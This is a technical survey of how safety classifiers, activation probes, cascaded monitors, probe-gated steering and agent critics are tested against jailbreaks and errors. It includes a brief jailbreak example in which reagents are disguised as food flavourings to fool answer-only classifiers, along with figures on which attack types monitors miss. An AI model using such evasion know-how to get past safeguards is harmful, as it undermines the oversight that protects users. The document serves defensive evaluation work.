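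For most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and measure how many attacks get through. They don't assign a weight to a missed attack, but the 0.1% limit implies one, equal to the number of extra refusals it would take to stop one more attack at that threshold. This implied weight changes with the classifier.

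The paper compares four systems. It gives computation as a percentage of what the oldest one needs.

| System | Computation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Refused traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
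| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The second system checks each answer together with its prompt, because attackers had learned to disguise answers. For example, they told the model to refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, which makes the answer look harmless to a classifier given only the answer.

Part of the savings in the last two rows comes from sending less traffic to the larger classifier. In the third system, the small classifier uses a third as much compute as the larger one and reads all traffic, while the larger one reads about 10%. The total is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. This explains only some of the drop from 150% to 27.8%, because Cunningham and colleagues also made the pipeline more efficient and updated the larger classifier, and they attribute a threefold reduction to that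 update alone. In the newest system, the probe uses almost no compute and escalated 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055, close to the eightfold saving over the third system that they report. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the added compute at about 1% of what running Claude requires.

The table makes the evidence on robustness look stronger than it is. High-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that get harmful answers to more than five of eight target questions, are rare. If the oldest and newest systems were equally vulnerable, and their 14 high-risk vulnerabilities were spread at random over the 893,000 queries, the newest system would have at most one of them about 15% of the time. The target questions and the rewards for finding attacks also changed between tests. There is better evidence that the newest system is robust: in about 1,700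 hours of attempts, no attack got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

Refusal rates are also hard to compare on small samples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first system of this kind raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, and that the increase wasn't statistically significant. That is about 19 more refusals. At the newest system's rate of 0.05%, the same sample would contain two or three refusals.

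### Different thresholds for the two stages

The first stage of a cascade should have a much lower threshold than the second. The second stage never checks a harmful exchange that the first stage has cleared, while a false alarm at the first stage usually leads to only one extra check.

Suppose blocking a harmful exchange prevents a harm as bad as 100 spoiled answers, and blocking a harmless one spoils one answer. By the earlier net-value reasoning, a probe that blocks on its own should do so when the probability of harm is above about 1%. Now suppose the probe only escalates exchanges to a second stage, which catches 90% of the harmful ones and refuses 1% of the harmless ones, and that each check is a thousandth as bad as spoiling an answer. If q is the probability of harm, the expected net value of escalating, measured in spoiled answers avoided, is 90q − 0.01(1 − q) − 0.001. This is positive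 when q is above about 0.012%, roughly 80 times lower than the threshold for blocking.

Cunningham and colleagues followed this logic in their third system. They set the first stage to flag the vast majority of known attacks and accepted that it would escalate about a tenth of traffic. They set the second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat. The Gemini cascade also needs a strict upper threshold, because prompts that score above it count as attacks without a second check.

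The two stages also need different tests. A first-stage probe needs to be tested on its detection rate at the escalation rate the operator can handle. A second-stage monitor receives only exchanges that already looked suspicious, so its false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how often it will be wrong. A probe can still help at the second stage if it makes different mistakes from the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. They also found that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

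The combination could also carry over the probe's weaknesses. With thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. These false alarms only add checks in the first stage, but they could lead to more refusals for scientists in the second, where the probe's score has a weight of 0.55.

### The high-stakes probes

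McKenzie and colleagues designed their probes for the first stage. They call an interaction high-stakes if its context indicates that what the model says or does could have substantial real-world consequences, such as a request for medical or investment advice. The label covers many legitimate requests, so an alarm is a reason to examine the interaction more closely rather than to refuse the request.

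The training data are synthetic. The researchers had GPT-4o generate high-stakes and low-stakes situations and write messages for each in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. GPT-4o also rated the stakes from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded examples rated 4 to 7 and those with uncertain ratings. They then trained a simple classifier on word counts and removed the examples it classified most easily, so that words like "trivial" wouldn't reveal the label. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report a final total of about 8,000 examples in a summary of the study.

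The probes read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B and were tested on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental health posts, tool use and attempts to provoke harmful answers in several languages. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, similar to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters doing the same task, and used about a millionth of the computation. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe had a detection rate of 43%, compared with 55% for the best language model.

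Adding 32 labelled examples from the datasets where the probe would be used raised mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. That is better than the prompted 70-billion-parameter model, but the researchers didn't test how much the fine-tuned language models would gain from the same examples.

GPT-4o labelled the test data too, so AUROC partly measures how well the probe reproduces GPT-4o's judgement. People who checked a sample agreed with 86.7% of GPT-4o's labels, and with each other in 77.6% of cases. The researchers also dropped ambiguous test cases, which real traffic would contain and which a monitor is most likely to get wrong.

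Individual words could still cause errors. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". Harmful requests also scored lower when they came after a mundane one. In one example, a request for instructions on harassing people in the street came after a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

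In McKenzie and colleagues' cascade, a language model checks the cases closest to the probe's median score, and the system averages its score with the probe's. When that model was a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, sending it 40% of cases worked as well as running it alone on all of them. Even a 1-billion-parameter model that was worse than the probe improved the results. The cascade came close to matching the prompted 70-billion-parameter model with far less computation.

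This routing rule depends on the test data being balanced. When half the cases are high-stakes, the median score lies near the boundary between the two groups. If only 1% were high-stakes, the cases around the median would be typical low-stakes conversations, and nearly all the high-stakes ones would score far higher. The rule would then use its checks on easy cases. A real service would need to escalate either the cases in a band around a chosen score, as in the Gemini cascade, or those with the highest scores.

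The balanced data also inflates precision. With 43% detection and a 1% false alarm rate, 98% of alarms are correct on the balanced data, but only about 30% would be correct if 1% of conversations were high-stakes.

### How many rare cases a test needs

The earlier formula for certifying a false-alarm limit also applies to misses. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 independent positive cases with no misses, since 0.99^299 is just under 5%. The requirement rises to 473 cases with one miss and 628 with two. Claiming a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no misses.

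If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample would need about 3 million correctly labelled conversations to contain 300 harmful ones. Balanced test sets avoid labelling so many by collecting harmful conversations separately, and they can still measure the detection rate if those conversations resemble the ones in real traffic. But calculating precision and expected loss requires the natural base rate, and measuring very low false-alarm rates requires a large sample of ordinary traffic. Kramár and colleagues used 33,132 short harmless prompts to measure such low rates.

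Their positive cases are much scarcer. One of their probes missed none of the long attacks. The researchers list 1,718 such attacks in the test set in an appendix, but report there that only 436 remained after they removed those that overlapped with the training data. The published miss rates suggest an even smaller number, since 3.03% and 87.88% exactly match 7 and 203 misses out of 231. With 231 cases, zero misses is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 1.3%. The false alarm rates for hard benign conversations with several turns likewise fit a set of only 61. The selected probe's 11.5% would then be 7 false alarms, and the true rate could be from about 6% to 22%.

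Synthetic positives make it easier to reach 300, but the guarantee then covers only attacks like those the generator produces. Variants of the same attack also aren't independent. The researchers made the test set's 17,108 known jailbreaks by applying a list of tricks to fewer than a thousand short attacks. Rewriting an attack can also make it harmless. For the attacks rewritten as stories, Kramár and colleagues had a language model check that the answer was at least as harmful as the answer a Gemini model without safety training gave to the original request.

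A miss rate also counts every miss equally. Suppose a test has 90 minor attacks and 10 severe ones, and a severe attack is 50 times as harmful as a minor one. One monitor misses 10 minor attacks, and another misses 5 minor and 3 severe ones. The second has the lower miss rate, 8% against 10%, but it lets through 26% of the total harm, against 1.7% for the first. The severity-weighted figure depends mostly on the ten severe cases, so it is much less certain than the miss rate.

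Neither company publishes such a figure. The Gemini formula gives each of the five attack sets the same weight, regardless of how harmful or common those attacks are. Cunningham and colleagues use a cut-off for severity. They count an answer as harmful if it meets at least half as many scoring criteria as an unprotected model's answer, so a barely usable recipe and a complete one can count the same.

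Reporting the worst group as well as the average would reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in a weighted average. The selected probe's average miss rate is 16.5%, but its worst is 42.5%, on attacks rewritten as stories. Flash's worst miss rate is 20.7%. The worst false alarm rate needs to be reported too, because a monitor can achieve a low worst-case miss rate by flagging too much. One of the Gemini probes missed at most 8.4% of any kind of attack, but it flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

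### Testing a ranking under other weights

Error rates, escalation rates and computing costs are measurements, but the weights of 50, 5 and 2, the 0.1% limit on refusals and the cut-off for a harmful answer are judgements. The weights of 0.55 and 0.45 in Anthropic's system only determine how it combines two scores, and don't represent how serious any error is. The base rate is measurable, but neither paper reports it.

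A reader can test the judgements by putting other weights into the formula. With the published error rates, Flash scores better than the selected probe when hard benign cases have a weight of 2. The probe does better if that weight is above about 6, because it raises fewer false alarms on those cases. A company with many security researchers among its customers might well choose a weight that high.

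A developer who cared less about misses would also raise the probe's threshold, so changing the miss weight while keeping the error rates in the table is misleading. With those rates, Flash wins however small the weight is. Kramár and colleagues also publish results with thresholds chosen for a miss weight of 1. The selected probe design's average miss rate then rises to 28.7%, while its false alarms fall to 0.3% on ordinary traffic and 1.8% on hard benign cases. Flash's error rates stay the same because it gives a yes-or-no answer with no threshold to adjust. The probe's weighted error is now 0.88%, against 1.32% for Flash, which drops from first place to eighth.

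If misses have a low weight, a probe can also rank well while missing nearly all attacks of one kind. In the second set of results, an attention probe that misses 92% of long attacks comes third.

Based on both sets of results, the stricter version of the probe beats Flash at any miss weight below about 2.4, and a threshold between the two published ones might extend that range. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a weight of 2.4 means that one miss is as bad as about 480 false alarms. An operator who thinks a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms should prefer the probe, and one who thinks it is as bad as 1,000 should prefer Flash, if cost is no concern.

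## Trials of steering triggered by a probe

A limit on false alarms controls how often a gate intervenes in harmless cases. Evaluators have to run the whole loop and compare its final answers with those of the model left alone to learn what each of these interventions does and how many errors are fixed after correct alarms. Four projects from 2026 did this with probes. In the three steering trials described below, the gates were better at limiting the damage from steering than at improving on an unsteered model. This may be because the direction that best detects a state is often poor at changing it.

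### Directions for reading and directions for steering

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is a signal for some concept plus noise, and the second is the same noise alone. On average, the first number is 2 higher in texts with the concept than in texts without it, and the second is the same in both. The difference in means is therefore (2, 0).

The mean difference is a mediocre probe because the noise hides the signal. A probe with weights (1, −1) works better because it subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the shared noise. If the shared noise has a standard deviation of 2, and the first number also has its own error with a standard deviation of 0.5, subtracting raises the AUROC from about 0.75 to above 0.99.

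Statisticians call it the Fisher discriminant. In general,

w = Σ⁻¹·Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference and Σ is the within-class covariance, a table of how much each number varies, and how each pair varies together, among texts of the same class. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ reduces the weight on directions in which texts of the same class already differ a lot. If both classes follow bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC.

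However, steering along the Fisher discriminant, (1, −1), is less effective than steering along the mean difference. If only the first number affects the model's answer, a push of length 1 moves that number by 1 along the mean difference but by only 0.71 along the Fisher discriminant. The push along the discriminant also lowers the second number, which is unrelated to the concept, and disturbs whatever the model uses that number for.

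Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether real models behave like this. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and a family of directions that runs from near the Fisher discriminant to the mean difference:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹·Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix, and a larger λ brings the direction closer to the mean difference. The unit of λ is the average within-class variance per coordinate.

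Stronger steering increases both the intended effect and the side effects, so the comparison between directions held the side effect equal. The side effect was the average change (KL divergence) in the model's next-token probabilities after each of 200 unrelated sentences. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the increase in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, it was the shift from negative words towards positive ones.

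Probes worked best at a λ of about 1 to 3 units, with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best at a λ between 10 and 316 units. In a sweep over ten layers, three models and two concepts, the best direction for steering was nearer the mean difference than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations, although the best ranges for the two overlapped in four of those 59.

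For truthfulness, the probe's direction at 1 unit had only 21 to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. The angle between the two directions explains most of this loss. Their cosine, the share of a push along the probe's direction that goes along the mean difference, was between 0.25 and 0.46. The limit on side effects let a push along the probe's direction be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, which isn't enough to compensate.

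The results for sentiment depend more on the setup. At first, the best probe direction steered about as well as the mean difference, but that probe used activations from whole reviews, while steering was applied to a short prompt. When the probe used activations from the same prompt, steering by 1 unit along its direction had only 22 to 54% of the mean difference's effect.

The 60 combinations come from only three models and two concepts, so they are far from independent. Sadeghi and Becker also measured shifts in probabilities, and these shifts may be too small to change an answer. Still, a developer who has found a good probe should build and test a separate direction for steering. In the trivia experiments, Roy and colleagues steered along their probe's own direction, which may be one reason they corrected nothing.

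### What ablation and steering checks establish

A steering check adds a direction to the activations and looks for a change in behaviour. Ablation removes the direction instead:

h ← h − (h·v)·v

where v has length 1. Afterwards, a linear probe that reads along v gives every activation the same score. If ablating v changes the model's answers much more than ablating random directions does, the model was using something that lies along v.

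In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) ran both checks on Llama-3.1-8B as it answered medical exam questions from MedQA. The study targeted errors that Liu calls overthinking, where the model wrongly answers a question that it gets right in at least six of ten attempts. These errors should be relatively easy to correct, because the model can evidently reach the right answer.

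The probe that separates overthinking from other errors is weak. It classifies 71.6% of errors correctly, but always guessing the more common class would get 66.7%. The abstract calls the 71.6% balanced accuracy, but the results section reports a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. The probe detects 34% of overthinking errors and wrongly flags 10% of other errors as overthinking.

Liu tried 29 steering configurations, including mean differences, probe directions and steering at several layers at once. None reliably improved accuracy, but on average this was because large effects in both directions mostly cancelled out. One typical configuration corrected 32.0% of the wrong answers and made 17.4% of the right ones wrong, for a net change in accuracy of −0.2 points. By the earlier break-even condition for whole systems, steering with these rates helps only if the model fails on more than 35.2% of questions,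 and it failed on 34.9%.

Some of these answers would have changed without any steering, because Liu generated answers with a little randomness. Accuracy without steering ranged from 64.0% to 67.4% across runs.

A steering experiment can also fail because of a bug, so Liu tested the same code by steering towards refusal on 50 borderline requests. The model refused 4 of them without steering and up to 9 with it, so the code does change behaviour.

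Ablating the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, correcting 131 answers but making 177 correct ones wrong. On a subset of 300 questions, ablating each of ten random directions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average, and the worst lowered it by 2.0 points. The model therefore seems to use something along the overthinking direction. Liu acknowledges that the direction may overlap with others the model needs for medical reasoning, or may be necessary for answering correctly.

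Random directions are a weak control here. An activation in this model has 4,096 numbers, so removing a random direction removes about 1/4,096 of its squared length on average. The overthinking direction probably accounts for much more. A fairer control would ablate other directions along which activations vary just as much. A second version of the ablation, which adjusted for within-class variation, lowered the score by 2.1 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

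A successful steering check shows that pushing along v can change behaviour, and a harmful ablation suggests that the model relies on v. Neither result implies that pushing along v corrects mistakes. In Liu's experiments, removing the direction did harm, but adding it did not help.

### When another mechanism makes the correction

To be useful in a gate, a probe only has to give different scores to the cases where the intervention helps and those where it doesn't. The probe's direction doesn't have to influence the model's behaviour, because the gate can trigger a separate intervention, such as a retry, a second model, or steering along another direction.

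In Liu's own data, for example, using a probe trained to recognise correct answers to choose the best of ten sampled answers to each question raised accuracy by 5.3 points to 70.7%. Using the probe instead to withhold the 40% of answers with the lowest scores raised accuracy on the remaining answers by 5.5 points to 72.3%. The probe's AUROC on the test questions was only 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best measure based on output probabilities.

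Taking the most common of the ten answers needed no probe and worked at least as well, with an accuracy of 72.7%. With three answers, the probe reached 70.6% and the majority vote 69.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Comparing the probe only with single answers would have left out this simpler alternative.

### The comparisons a trial needs

A short formula shows how much of a gate's value comes from the probe. Let e be the effect of steering on one case: 1 if steering repairs the answer, −1 if it spoils it, and 0 if it does neither. (If repairs and spoiled answers differ in importance, e can use the losses L and c instead.) Let g be 1 if the gate steers the case and 0 if it doesn't, and let s be the share of cases that the gate steers. The average value of the gate is then

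mean(g·e) = s·mean(e) + cov(g, e)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when the gate tends to steer the cases that benefit. A gate that steers the same share of cases at random has an expected covariance of zero, so its expected value is s·mean(e). The probe's contribution is the difference in value between the probe gate and this random gate.

In Liu's gated trial, for example, the model got 120 of 300 questions wrong without steering. Steering on every question corrected 39 of those answers but made 63 right answers wrong, so accuracy fell by 8 percentage points. A gate that steered on a random 40% of the questions would lose only about 3.2 points. A gate can therefore avoid most of the loss just by steering less often, even if it can't detect errors. A perfect gate, which steered only on the 120 questions the model got wrong, would correct the same 39 answers without spoiling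 any, and accuracy would rise by 13 points.

A sound trial needs several comparisons because each isolates a different part of the system.

| Compare the probe gate with | The difference measures |
|---|---|
| Never steering | Whether the whole system is worth having |
| Always steering | Whether leaving some cases alone helps |
| A random gate that steers equally often | Whether the probe picks cases better than chance |
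| A cheap gate based on output probabilities | Whether reading activations adds anything |
| Weaker steering of every case, with the same side effect | Whether a gate is better than turning down the strength |
| A perfect gate | How much better detection could still add |

Developers often gate steering with a probe to reduce side effects, but steering every input more weakly could also reduce them. Comparing the two tests whether the probe justifies the extra complexity. Testing a perfect gate, which steers only the inputs that need it, helps developers decide what to improve next. If even a perfect gate gains little, the intervention is too weak and a better probe won't help.

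A perfect gate can seem more effective than it is when the model samples its answers at random, because some wrong answers would become right on a second attempt even without steering. Running the model twice without steering shows how many answers change by chance.

### Medical questions

In Liu's gated trial, a probe estimated the probability of a correct answer at every token as Llama-3.1-8B generated it. The gate applied steering whenever this probability was too low. The table compares the results with those obtained without steering.

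| Policy | Repaired | Spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer every token | 39 | 63 | −8.0 points |
| Steer when the probability is below 0.5 | 37 | 46 | −3.0 points |
| Same gate, steering along the probe's direction | 38 | 37 | +0.3 points |
| Steer when the probability is below 0.3 | 35 | 31 | +1.3 points |
| Scale the strength by the probe's output | 45 | 37 | +2.7 points |

The better gates reduced the damage to about zero, but none of the gated versions was reliably better or worse than no steering. With only 300 questions, the trial was too small to rule out a useful gain. For the version with the largest gain, the 95% interval calculated from the counts is roughly −3 to +9 points.

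The simple gate was barely selective. Liu had trained the probe on the last token of finished answers, but used it on every token of unfinished ones. The probe gave a probability below 0.5 on 93% of those tokens, even though 60% of the model's answers were correct. With the threshold at 0.3, the gate still steered 61% of tokens. Choosing the threshold using tokens from the middle of answers would have controlled how often the gate triggered steering, but it wouldn't have made the probe any better at telling good answers from bad ones partway through.

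The trial had no random gate, so there is no good estimate of how many points an uninformed gate would have lost. If the damage were proportional to the number of steered tokens, steering a random 61% of them would lose about 5 points, and the gain of 1.3 points would suggest that the probe helped identify when to steer. But Liu also found that steering only the second half of the tokens lost 7 points, as many as steering all of them in the same test, and steering only the first half lost 11.

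Liu found more direct evidence that the probe couldn't pick out the questions where steering would help. The correlation between the probe's confidence on a question and the effect of steering on that question was −0.002. If steering helps equally on high-scoring and low-scoring questions, the covariance in the formula is about zero, and a gate based on those scores is no better than a random one.

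Timing may be part of the problem. A probe applied at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, identified overthinking with a balanced accuracy of only 54.4%, where 50% is chance. Information about overthinking appears as the model reasons, so the probe is most reliable when the answer is finished and steering can no longer change it.

Liu got the best result without a gate, by training a small neural network to adjust activations at one layer. It raised accuracy by 2.8 points on the full set of 1,273 questions, correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 right ones wrong. A perfect gate would keep the corrections, avoid the new errors and gain 11 points, minus whatever share of the corrections was luck. Better detection than this probe provides could therefore still be valuable.

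### Abstaining instead of guessing

Sadeghi and Becker used steering to make models say "I don't know" more often when they would otherwise guess. They asked the three models 4,000 trivia questions from the PopQA dataset and recorded each model's most likely answer and five sampled answers to each question. They called an error uncertain if none of the six answers was correct and at most two of the samples repeated the most likely answer, and confident if at least four did.

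The steering direction was the mean difference between questions with no correct answer among the six and questions with at least one. Steering every question turned 44% of uncertain errors into abstentions in Llama, 30% in Qwen and 18% in Gemma, compared with 7%, 9% and 1% for a random direction with the same side effect. With the steering direction, only 2 to 5% of confident errors became abstentions, and no gate can raise that share because the steering itself is too weak.

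The gate was a probe that read the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. Sadeghi and Becker set the threshold so that the probe flagged about 10% of the questions the model answered correctly. They decided in advance that the gate would pass if it kept at least 80% of the extra abstentions on uncertain errors and lost at most half as many correct answers as steering every question. It passed in Qwen but failed in Llama and Gemma.

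They also tried a gate based on entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible first tokens of the answer. This gate needs no probe because the model computes these probabilities anyway. Each cell in the table below gives the number of uncertain errors that became abstentions, then the number of correct answers lost, both calculated from the published percentages.

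| Policy | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer every question | 80, 63 lost | 37, 14 lost | 60, 5 lost |
| Probe gate | 52, 21 lost | 31, 4 lost | 57, 4 lost |
| Entropy gate | 72, 29 lost | 28, 6 lost | 59, 4 lost |
| Weaker steering of every question | 45, 21 lost | 15, 4 lost | 49, 4 lost |

The last row shows steering without the probe gate, at a strength reduced so that it loses as many correct answers as steering with the gate. For the same number of correct answers lost, gating prevented more uncertain errors than reducing the strength did in all three models, and about twice as many in Qwen.

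A random gate that steered a third of the questions would keep about a third of the benefit and lose about a third as many answers as steering every question. In Llama, the probe gate kept 65% of the benefit with 33% of the lost answers, and in Qwen it kept 84% with 29%, so the probe picked cases better than chance. In Gemma, it kept 95% of the benefit with 80% of the lost answers, but that 80% is four lost answers instead of five, so one answer would change the result.

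The preset test can disagree with a comparison based on losses. The probe gate failed the test in Llama because it kept 65% of the benefit instead of the required 80%. But steering every question in Llama prevents 28 more uncertain errors than the probe gate and loses 42 more correct answers, so it is better only if a wrong answer is more than 1.5 times as bad as losing a correct one.

In Llama, the entropy gate passed the test and looks like the better choice for most purposes. It prevented 20 more errors than the probe gate but lost 8 more correct answers, so the probe gate is better only if losing a correct answer is more than 2.5 times as bad as giving a wrong one. In Qwen, the probe gate prevented more errors and lost fewer correct answers. These results justify testing a probe against entropy for each model, but not a general preference for either.

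This gate decides only once, before the answer begins, so the gated system gives the steered answer to every flagged question and the unsteered answer to all the others. Sadeghi and Becker checked that this held for at least 99.7% of questions. Having saved one steered and one unsteered answer to each question, they could calculate the result of the entropy gate, or of any other threshold, without generating new answers. This doesn't work for a gate that acts on every token, because each decision to steer changes the text that the probe scores next.

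### Protecting useful checks

Steering can also make reasoning models write less. These models often stop to check their work, in paragraphs that start with words such as "Wait", and many of these checks don't change the answer. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) added a fixed direction at paragraph breaks to push the model to continue the solution instead.

On GSM8K, a dataset of school maths problems, this steering shortened Qwen3-1.7B's output by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. On 128 competition problems, it shortened the output by only 14% and lowered accuracy by 7 points. Random directions of the same strength didn't shorten the output, so the effect depends on the direction. Accuracy may fall further on competition problems because more of the model's checks are necessary on hard problems.

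Vitenko therefore built a gate that switches steering off when a useful check is about to begin. Vitenko forced the model to give an answer before and after each check, and counted the check as useful if the answer changed from wrong to right. Only 1.8% of checks were useful, and in 41% the answer was right both times. A probe at each paragraph break predicted, with an AUROC of 0.84, whether a useful check would come next. When the probe fired, the gate skipped steering at that break and the next three.

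Vitenko compared this gate with one that skipped steering at random and left the same share of breaks unsteered. On 400 of the harder problems from the MATH dataset, with four answers to each, the probe gate's accuracy was 1.0 point lower than the random gate's (95% interval for the difference, −2.7 to +0.6). Although the probe had an AUROC of 0.84, its gate was no better than the random one at protecting accuracy, and it saved fewer tokens (20.1% compared with 29.5%).

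The base rate probably explains much of this. If the probe's scores follow bell-shaped distributions, an AUROC of 0.84 corresponds to detecting about 55% of useful checks at a false-alarm rate of 10%. When 1.8% of cases are useful checks, only about 9% of alarms are correct. The share of correct alarms would be even lower across all paragraph breaks, because many breaks don't lead to a check. The probe may also fire mostly where the model is about to check something, whether or not the check is useful. Steering saves the most tokens at those breaks, so skipping them gives up more of the token savings than skipping breaks at random.

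Changing the direction didn't make the steering more selective either. Vitenko built a direction using only checks that left a right answer unchanged, and it was almost identical to the direction built from useful checks, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99.

A trial should also compare the steering itself with a simple alternative. When Vitenko asked the model to solve problems concisely, output on GSM8K fell by 34.9%, with no clear change in accuracy. Steering cut output by about 11 percentage points more, so its advantage over a one-line instruction is much smaller than the headline figure.

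### Dropping risky continuations

A probe can also be used to choose between continuations the model has already begun, which requires no steering direction. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, tests this with a probe that reads three layers of the company's Ling-3.0-flash model and scores how unsafe an answer is so far.

The team chose 16 prompts, each paired with the safe opening of an answer, for which three to five of eight trial continuations were unsafe. They generated 24 different 64-token branches from each opening, recorded the probe's score at the end of every branch, and completed each branch eight times. Another safety model judged the 3,072 completed answers.

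Without any selection, about 76% of the results were unsafe, and dropping branches at random barely changed this rate. Dropping the half with the highest probe scores lowered it to 53%, which means that about 99% of the results from the dropped half were unsafe. A perfect selector, which dropped the branches with the most unsafe results, also reached 53%. When the team dropped 90% of branches, the rate was 22% with the probe and close to zero with perfect selection.

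These figures may overstate how well the probe would work in use. If the team ranked all 384 branches together, some of the improvement could come from dropping most branches of the riskiest prompts. A deployed system couldn't do that, because it has to respond to every prompt. The ranking therefore needs to work among branches of the same prompt. It's also unclear why 76% of the results were unsafe when the team had chosen prompts for which about half of the trial continuations were unsafe. Even after the probe dropped half the branches, most of the remaining results were unsafe, so a service would still need to be able to refuse.

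The *SingProbe Technical Report* also describes SingProbe-Med, which applies an intervention against medical risks only to the parts of an answer that the probe flags. A trial of such a system should report repaired and spoiled answers separately, because a single safety score can improve while many safe answers get worse. It should also report when the probe raises an alarm, because an alarm after the dangerous advice can't prevent the user from reading it.

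### Probes on generated and steered text

Researchers usually train probes on finished texts, but a gate has to score text the model is still writing. SingProbe's detector for made-up claims had an average AUROC of 0.80 on answers written in advance and 0.73 on answers that Ling-3.0-flash wrote during the test. For a smaller model in the same family, the average fell from 0.78 to 0.68. Neither test involved steering, and the two used different questions, which may account for part of the drop.

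Steering can also change the probe's score directly. If the probe reads a layer just after steering has added α·v to it, the new score is

w·(h + α·v) + b = old score + α·(w·v)

In the two-number example, the probe's weights are (1, −1), so a push of 2 along (1, 0) raises the score by 2, the average gap between the two classes. Text without the concept would then score like text with it, even if the push had no effect on the rest of the model. The opposite push would lower the score in the same way, so a fall in alarms after steering is poor evidence that the steering worked.

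A probe at an earlier layer than the steering avoids this direct shift. Steering can then affect the score only through the words the model goes on to write, though these may still be unlike anything in the probe's training data. For example, Vitenko had labelled checks in reasoning produced without steering, but the gate ran on reasoning that steering had already altered. Some of the training examples, and some of the examples used to set the threshold, should therefore come from partly finished answers produced with the gate running. Changing the gate changes those answers, so its threshold needs checking again after every major change.

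### How many questions a trial needs

Averages over a few hundred questions are often too imprecise to show whether a gate helps. In a trial that compares the same questions with and without the gate, an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level requires about

n = 7.85 · (share of answers that change between right and wrong) / (gain)²

Liu's best gated version changed 82 of 300 answers (27%). At that rate, detecting a gain of 2 percentage points would take about 5,300 questions, four times the size of the full MedQA test set.

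A gate that rarely intervenes is easier to test because it changes fewer answers. If only 3% of answers changed, about 590 questions would be enough to detect the same gain. Removing randomness from the model's answers helps for the same reason. Sadeghi and Becker always used the model's most likely next token, and when they reran the models without steering, at least 99.3% of the outcomes were the same. Nearly every difference between their steered and unsteered runs was therefore due to steering.

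## Paired runs with and without intervention

Liu counted repaired and spoiled answers by comparing the same questions with and without steering. Researchers can do the same with agents by running each task once with the agent alone and once with a monitor that may intervene. The net benefit is the number of recovered tasks minus the number of disrupted ones.

The monitors in this section read text, not activations. A developer could use the same design with a probe, because the counting doesn't depend on what the monitor reads. The measured rates are less likely to carry over, because they depend on which runs the monitor flags and what it then does. But a probe could trigger the same retries and warnings, so how agents respond to them is relevant to probes too.

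### A critic for three agents

Vasudev and colleagues trained their critic, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on 7,636 steps from agents' attempts at the benchmarks HotpotQA and GAIA. GAIA is a set of assistant tasks that often need web searches or other tools. They labelled each step with the final outcome of its run, so the critic estimates at every step whether the run will fail. Its AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.94.

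When the critic's estimated probability of failure exceeded 60%, the system intervened in one of two ways. A rollback undid the agent's last action and let it try again. A warning left the action in place but told the agent to reconsider because the critic predicted failure. The researchers tested each intervention with the critic's raw probabilities and with recalibrated ones, which makes four variants. The agents had 15 steps per task, and the critic could intervene up to three times.

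The third benchmark, ALFWorld, simulates household chores in text. The critic wasn't trained on any ALFWorld runs, so its AUROC of 0.94 doesn't describe its accuracy there. The table shows each model's success rate without intervention and the change, in percentage points, with the best and worst variants.

| Benchmark and model | Alone | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −2.3 | −7.3 |
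| HotpotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −25.5 | −29.3 |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −4.4 | −10.0 |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −3.3 | −11.1 |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −30.0 | −34.5 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +2.8 | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | +0.5 | −0.8 |

The study could reliably detect changes of about 5 points on HotpotQA, 12 on GAIA and 4 on ALFWorld. MiniMax's drop was far larger than this, but most of the other changes were too small to detect reliably. In one control, the researchers removed the text of the warning, which should leave the agent undisturbed. Qwen still scored 52.0% on HotpotQA, 5 points below its score without intervention, so gaps of this size may be noise.

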